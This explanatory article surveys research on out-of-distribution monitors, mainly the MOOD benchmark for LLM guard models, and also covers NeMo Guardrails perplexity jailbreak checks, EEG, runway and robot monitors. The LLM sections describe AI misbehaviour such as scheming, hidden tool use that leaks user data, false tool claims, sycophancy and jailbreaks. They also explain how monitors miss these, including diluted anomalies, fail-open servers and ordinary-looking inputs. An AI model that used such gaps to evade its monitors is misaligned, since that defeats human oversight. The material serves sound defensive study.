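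Developers who deploy a language model often add a guard model, a second network that classifies each conversation as safe or unsafe. It learns from labelled examples, so it may not recognise kinds of misbehaviour that the examples leave out. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether density scores could catch some of what a guard model misses. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

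Existing guard models are hard to test this way, because their developers have already trained them on vast safety datasets. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of about 85,000 labelled conversations, which left out seven kinds of misbehaviour:

- jailbreaks, in which a specially written prompt gets the model to comply with a harmful request
- false claims about tools, such as telling the user that a failed function call succeeded
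- hidden tool use, such as sending a user's data to a third party without saying so
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be under test and plans for a harmful outcome later
- extreme sycophancy
- attempts to control what the user does

The researchers then added two density scores to the guard model. The first is the perplexity of the conversation under a language model that they fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. For the second, they fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's internal activations on safe conversations, taken at the last token, and measured each new conversation's Mahalanobis distance from it. The combined score is

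guard score + λ · density score,

where λ is the largest weight that does not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. This choice requires no OOD examples. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of them.

The table shows recall, the percentage of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters.

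| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
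| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

These averages include the familiar kinds in the first row. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% for the guard model to 39.2% with both density scores. Jailbreaks account for more than 40% of that gain. On the three kinds that involve tools or code, none of these monitors caught more than 8.5%.

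Adding density scores sometimes helped more than using a much larger guard model. With Qwen2.5, another family of open models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 36.7% with both scores, while one with 32 billion reached 36.0% without them. The largest Gemma model gained much less from both scores, rising from 40.4% to 40.8%, but it reached 43.0% with Mahalanobis distance alone. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

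As with image embeddings, the choice of features mattered. Mahalanobis distance raised the 9B model's average recall to 44.8% with the guard model's activations, but only to 39.4% with the original pretrained model's activations at the same token.

### Diluted anomalies and harmless surprises

Perplexity averages over every token, so a short anomaly in a long conversation has little effect on it. Suppose that ordinary conversations average 2 nats of surprise per token, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between conversations. A threshold with 1% false alarms is then about 2.47 nats, which is a perplexity of 11.8. If a conversation of 500 tokens contains a false statement of ten tokens at 8 nats each, its average is

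(490 × 2 + 10 × 8)/500 = 2.12 nats.

This is a perplexity of 8.3, so the conversation passes. If the conversation instead contains a sycophantic reply of 200 tokens at 4 nats each, the average is 2.8 nats and the monitor flags the conversation, although no token is as surprising as those in the false statement.

Feng and colleagues saw this pattern when they examined the perplexity of individual tokens. In one sycophantic reply, much of the flattering language was surprising. In another conversation, the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator, but few of the tokens were surprising. A monitor could score short passages separately, but a long conversation contains many passages, and each could trigger a false alarm.

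Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness, in that it added relatively little for sycophantic and controlling replies. When Feng and colleagues projected the activations of a larger guard model onto two dimensions, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and these replies fell along the same line. Conversations about tools and code lay further from it, and there Mahalanobis distance gave larger relative gains, though from a recall near zero. The researchers think the guard model may have merged distinctions that its training did not require, as image encoders can.

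A density score also flags harmless text that is unfamiliar. The researchers measured this by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. Both monitors had a false-alarm rate of 1% on the familiar safe conversations used to calibrate them.

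Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian reduced the 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. A few examples can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the data in each direction. Suppose 40,000 familiar conversations have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, and the Swahili ones lie 10 units away, or 100 standard deviations. Adding 20 of them raises the variance from 0.01 to about 0.06, which puts the other Swahili conversations only about 41 standard deviations away. The wider Gaussian would also assign smaller distances to anything else in that direction, whether harmful or not. The unchanged recall does not rule this out, because it does not measure detection of harmful conversations in Swahili.

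### How many alarms would be real

If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, a monitor with the combined Gemma monitor's 45.7% recall and 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 46 of the 100 bad conversations in a million. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 220 would be real. With the guard model alone, about one in 259 would be real. Adding the density scores would catch about seven more bad conversations per million without adding false alarms.

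That calculation assumes that harmless live traffic resembles the conversations used to set the threshold. Suppose instead that 1% of it is in a language new to the monitor, and that the monitor flags 97.8% of those conversations, as the version with both density scores did for Swahili. False alarms then nearly double to about 19,700, and only one alarm in 430 is real.

For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 22,000. A test set of 2,160 safe conversations is far too small to verify that rate. Stricter thresholds also reduce the benefit of the density scores. Feng and colleagues tested a false-alarm rate of 0.5% in a separate comparison, whose figures at 1% differ slightly from those above. The guard model alone had an average recall of 33.7%, and adding both density scores raised it only to 35.5%.

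Operators can reduce the number of alarms people must review by using the monitor as a first filter and running a slower check on the conversations it flags. If that check dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 41 real ones would remain for people to review. Those figures are hypothetical, and achieving them would require the slower check to work on unfamiliar conversations too.

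### Perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library that developers can place between users and a language model, includes two checks that use perplexity to detect jailbreaks. Both measure perplexity with GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. The tutorial *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents them as a cheap and fast alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe. The reference page *Jailbreak Protection* gives their formulas and error rates.

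The first check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. A prompt of length 2,000 with a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is flagged, but with a perplexity of 50 it would score 40 and pass. The check therefore flags long, predictable text, the opposite of what a low-density monitor flags. On NVIDIA's dataset, it caught 31.19% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 7.44%. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, only about one alarm in 2,400 would be real.

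The second check measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. It is meant to catch GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of characters, often close to gibberish, to a harmful request. Scoring the two ends separately means the string's perplexity is averaged with less of the surrounding text. The check detected 49 of 50 such attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. At the same base rate, about one alarm in five would be real if every jailbreak were of this type. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guaranteed the high detection rate, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check would detect new attacks.

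Together, the two checks resemble a typicality monitor, because one can flag text for being too predictable and the other for being too surprising. Inputs chosen to look ordinary can pass such checks.

NVIDIA intends both checks only for English and warns of significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code, much as Feng and colleagues found with Swahili. If the server that runs the checks goes down or responds too slowly, the library logs the failure and lets the prompt through without notifying the application that called it. The product is available for real use, but its published error rates come from a dataset of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, so they do not measure its performance on live traffic.

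### EEG classifiers

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested monitors for classifiers that could help doctors interpret these recordings. One of their two hospital datasets covers more than 2,300 people and labels each recording as normal or abnormal. The other covers 1,122 people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

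The researchers trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments without labels, and a separate classifier with labels. They then altered test recordings to imitate mistakes a hospital might make, such as using the wrong sampling rate or plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets. The table gives the AUROC for some of these changes on the first dataset. Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance come from the classifier, and the other scores come from the flow. The code tests are the ones Bomatter and colleagues had previously tried on photographs.

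| Change to the recording | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.517 | 0.851 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Slow activity removed (below 8 Hz) | 0.446 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
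| Fast activity removed (above 15 Hz) | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

Plain likelihood detected a change of reference electrode well, but it almost always scored recordings without fast activity higher than familiar recordings, with an AUROC of 0.007 on the second dataset. Removing fast activity makes the signal smoother, and smoother signals received higher likelihoods, as blurred photographs do. The familiar segments with the highest likelihood were completely flat, like the output of a disconnected sensor. On recordings with a doubled sampling rate, the AUROC of likelihood fell as the training set grew.

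Bomatter and Gouk also measured whether the monitors prevented wrong diagnoses. The classifier correctly classified 80.5% of unaltered segments in the first dataset. When they added an equal number of segments with a doubled sampling rate, overall accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on the altered segments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They calibrated the code tests for 1% false alarms on held-out recordings. The tests rejected 1.5% of the unaltered segments and nearly all the altered ones, and accuracy on the remaining segments was 80.7%. Rejecting segments with low softmax confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

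Without altered segments, however, rejecting low-confidence segments raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, while the code tests raised it only to 80.8%. Using both methods gave 84.1% accuracy with or without the altered segments. The two scores thus catch different errors, since low confidence marks familiar but hard cases and the code tests mark recordings unlike any the classifier has learned from.

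### Runway detection for landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, training on some runways and testing on others.

Their simple density monitor computes the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and compares each value with a beta distribution, a flexible curve on a fixed interval, fitted to the training images. It rejects the image if any of the four values is too extreme. The researchers compared it with two other monitors. A rule-based monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the system's intended operating conditions. A feature monitor checks whether the network's internal features fall inside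 boxes drawn around those of its correct detections.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The density monitor rejected about 20% of the images the network got wrong and 19% of those it got right, so it was hardly better than rejecting images at random. The rule-based monitor did little better, rejecting 23% and 20% respectively. The feature monitor rejected 20% of the images the network got wrong but only 8% of the others.

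The density monitor did catch more errors when the researchers corrupted the images. The figures below are percentages of all images in each test.

| Images | Network wrong | Density monitor: errors caught | Density monitor: correct outputs rejected | Feature monitor: errors caught | Feature monitor: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
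| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Light Gaussian noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Strong brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

With light noise, the density monitor caught every error by rejecting almost every image, including nearly all those the network handled correctly. With medium frosted blur, it missed most of the errors. Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare corruptions. On ordinary images, all three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of all images. The researchers conclude that the systems would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

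### Robots that learn from demonstrations

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a flow to predict when a robot would fail. The robot's policy, the network that chooses its actions, had learned tasks from human demonstrations. The researchers fitted the flow to camera features and joint positions from successful runs, then tried two scores for each new observation, its log-density and the squared length of its code, which determines the code's density under a standard Gaussian.

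The code score omits the flow's volume term, which the researchers considered hard to estimate in many dimensions. In the early Glow experiments, that term also gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. Xu and colleagues tested nine scores, including some that don't use a density, and found the code score the most consistent.

The trials measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes passed. Guessing gives 50%. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills. An engineer would not know in advance which score would work best, so a monitor that used a single score would probably do somewhat worse.

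New conditions caused many false alarms on the real robots. When the towel started out crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or the cleaning cloth was a new colour, most scores did worse with thresholds set under familiar conditions, and sometimes flagged almost every successful run. Recalibrating on successful runs under the new conditions helped, but an operator would first have to collect those runs. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

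*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested the code score on five other tasks, where its balanced accuracy averaged 69% and ranged from 55% to 92%. The paper's own monitor, which raises an alarm only when both the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's possible actions vary widely, averaged 78%. It caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either sign was enough to raise an alarm, the monitor caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

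Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, also conclude that unfamiliar observations alone are not a reliable sign of failure. They train several copies of a policy and estimate the average KL divergence between the copies' action distributions. Here KL measures how much the copies disagree about what to do, not how well a density fits the inputs. The score's overall accuracy in detecting failures was eight percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

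### Wrong outputs or unfamiliar inputs

The robot and landing results support a broader objection by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), who argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should catch a network's wrong outputs, whether or not the inputs are familiar. Unlike familiarity, which depends only on the data, errors also depend on the network, so two networks trained on the same images may need different monitors.

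One study tested how useful a perfect OOD detector would be by using the true label of each image, familiar or OOD, as the detector's output. It used 27 combinations of familiar and OOD images, each with two networks. When the OOD images showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many images that the networks classified correctly.

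One of their examples shows both problems. A network classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them. Given 10,000 photographs of each kind, a perfect OOD detector would reject all the brightened ones, which would prevent 1,960 errors but also discard 8,040 correct answers. It would still let through the 630 errors on ordinary photographs.

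Those tests contain a large share of OOD images. If only one image in a thousand showed a new class, among 100,000 images the classifier would make 100 unavoidable errors on new classes and about 6,300 errors on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch less than 2% of these errors. Guérin and colleagues also found that the best monitor for detecting OOD images was not always the best for detecting errors, so an engineer who relied on OOD benchmarks could choose the wrong monitor.

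Flagging unfamiliar inputs can still be justified. An engineer can test a network before deployment to estimate its error rate on familiar inputs and decide whether that rate is acceptable, but the estimate is a poor guide to its error rate on inputs unlike those in the test. Hodge and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case applies only under the operating conditions it describes, so operators need to know when the system has left those conditions, even if its output is right.

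Wrong outputs are also harder to recognise on unfamiliar inputs. The feature monitor for runway detection looks for signs of error, but it caught only about an eighth of errors under light noise. Softmax confidence barely changed when changes in EEG recordings reduced the classifier to near guessing. MOOD's guard model evaluates the conversation itself, including the model's replies, but it caught none of the insecure code. A monitor trained to recognise wrong outputs can fail on new inputs for the same reason as the network it monitors.

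Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs in tests, provided that the tests count wrong outputs. Most OOD scores can be used unchanged in such tests, and a density score may do well if the network performs badly on the unfamiliar inputs.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues use an external verifier to score a language model's outputs as it produces them, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a calibrated threshold. This simple monitor was competitive with more complex statistical tests on mathematical reasoning and on prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. It requires a verifier that can judge the output, rather than a density over the inputs.
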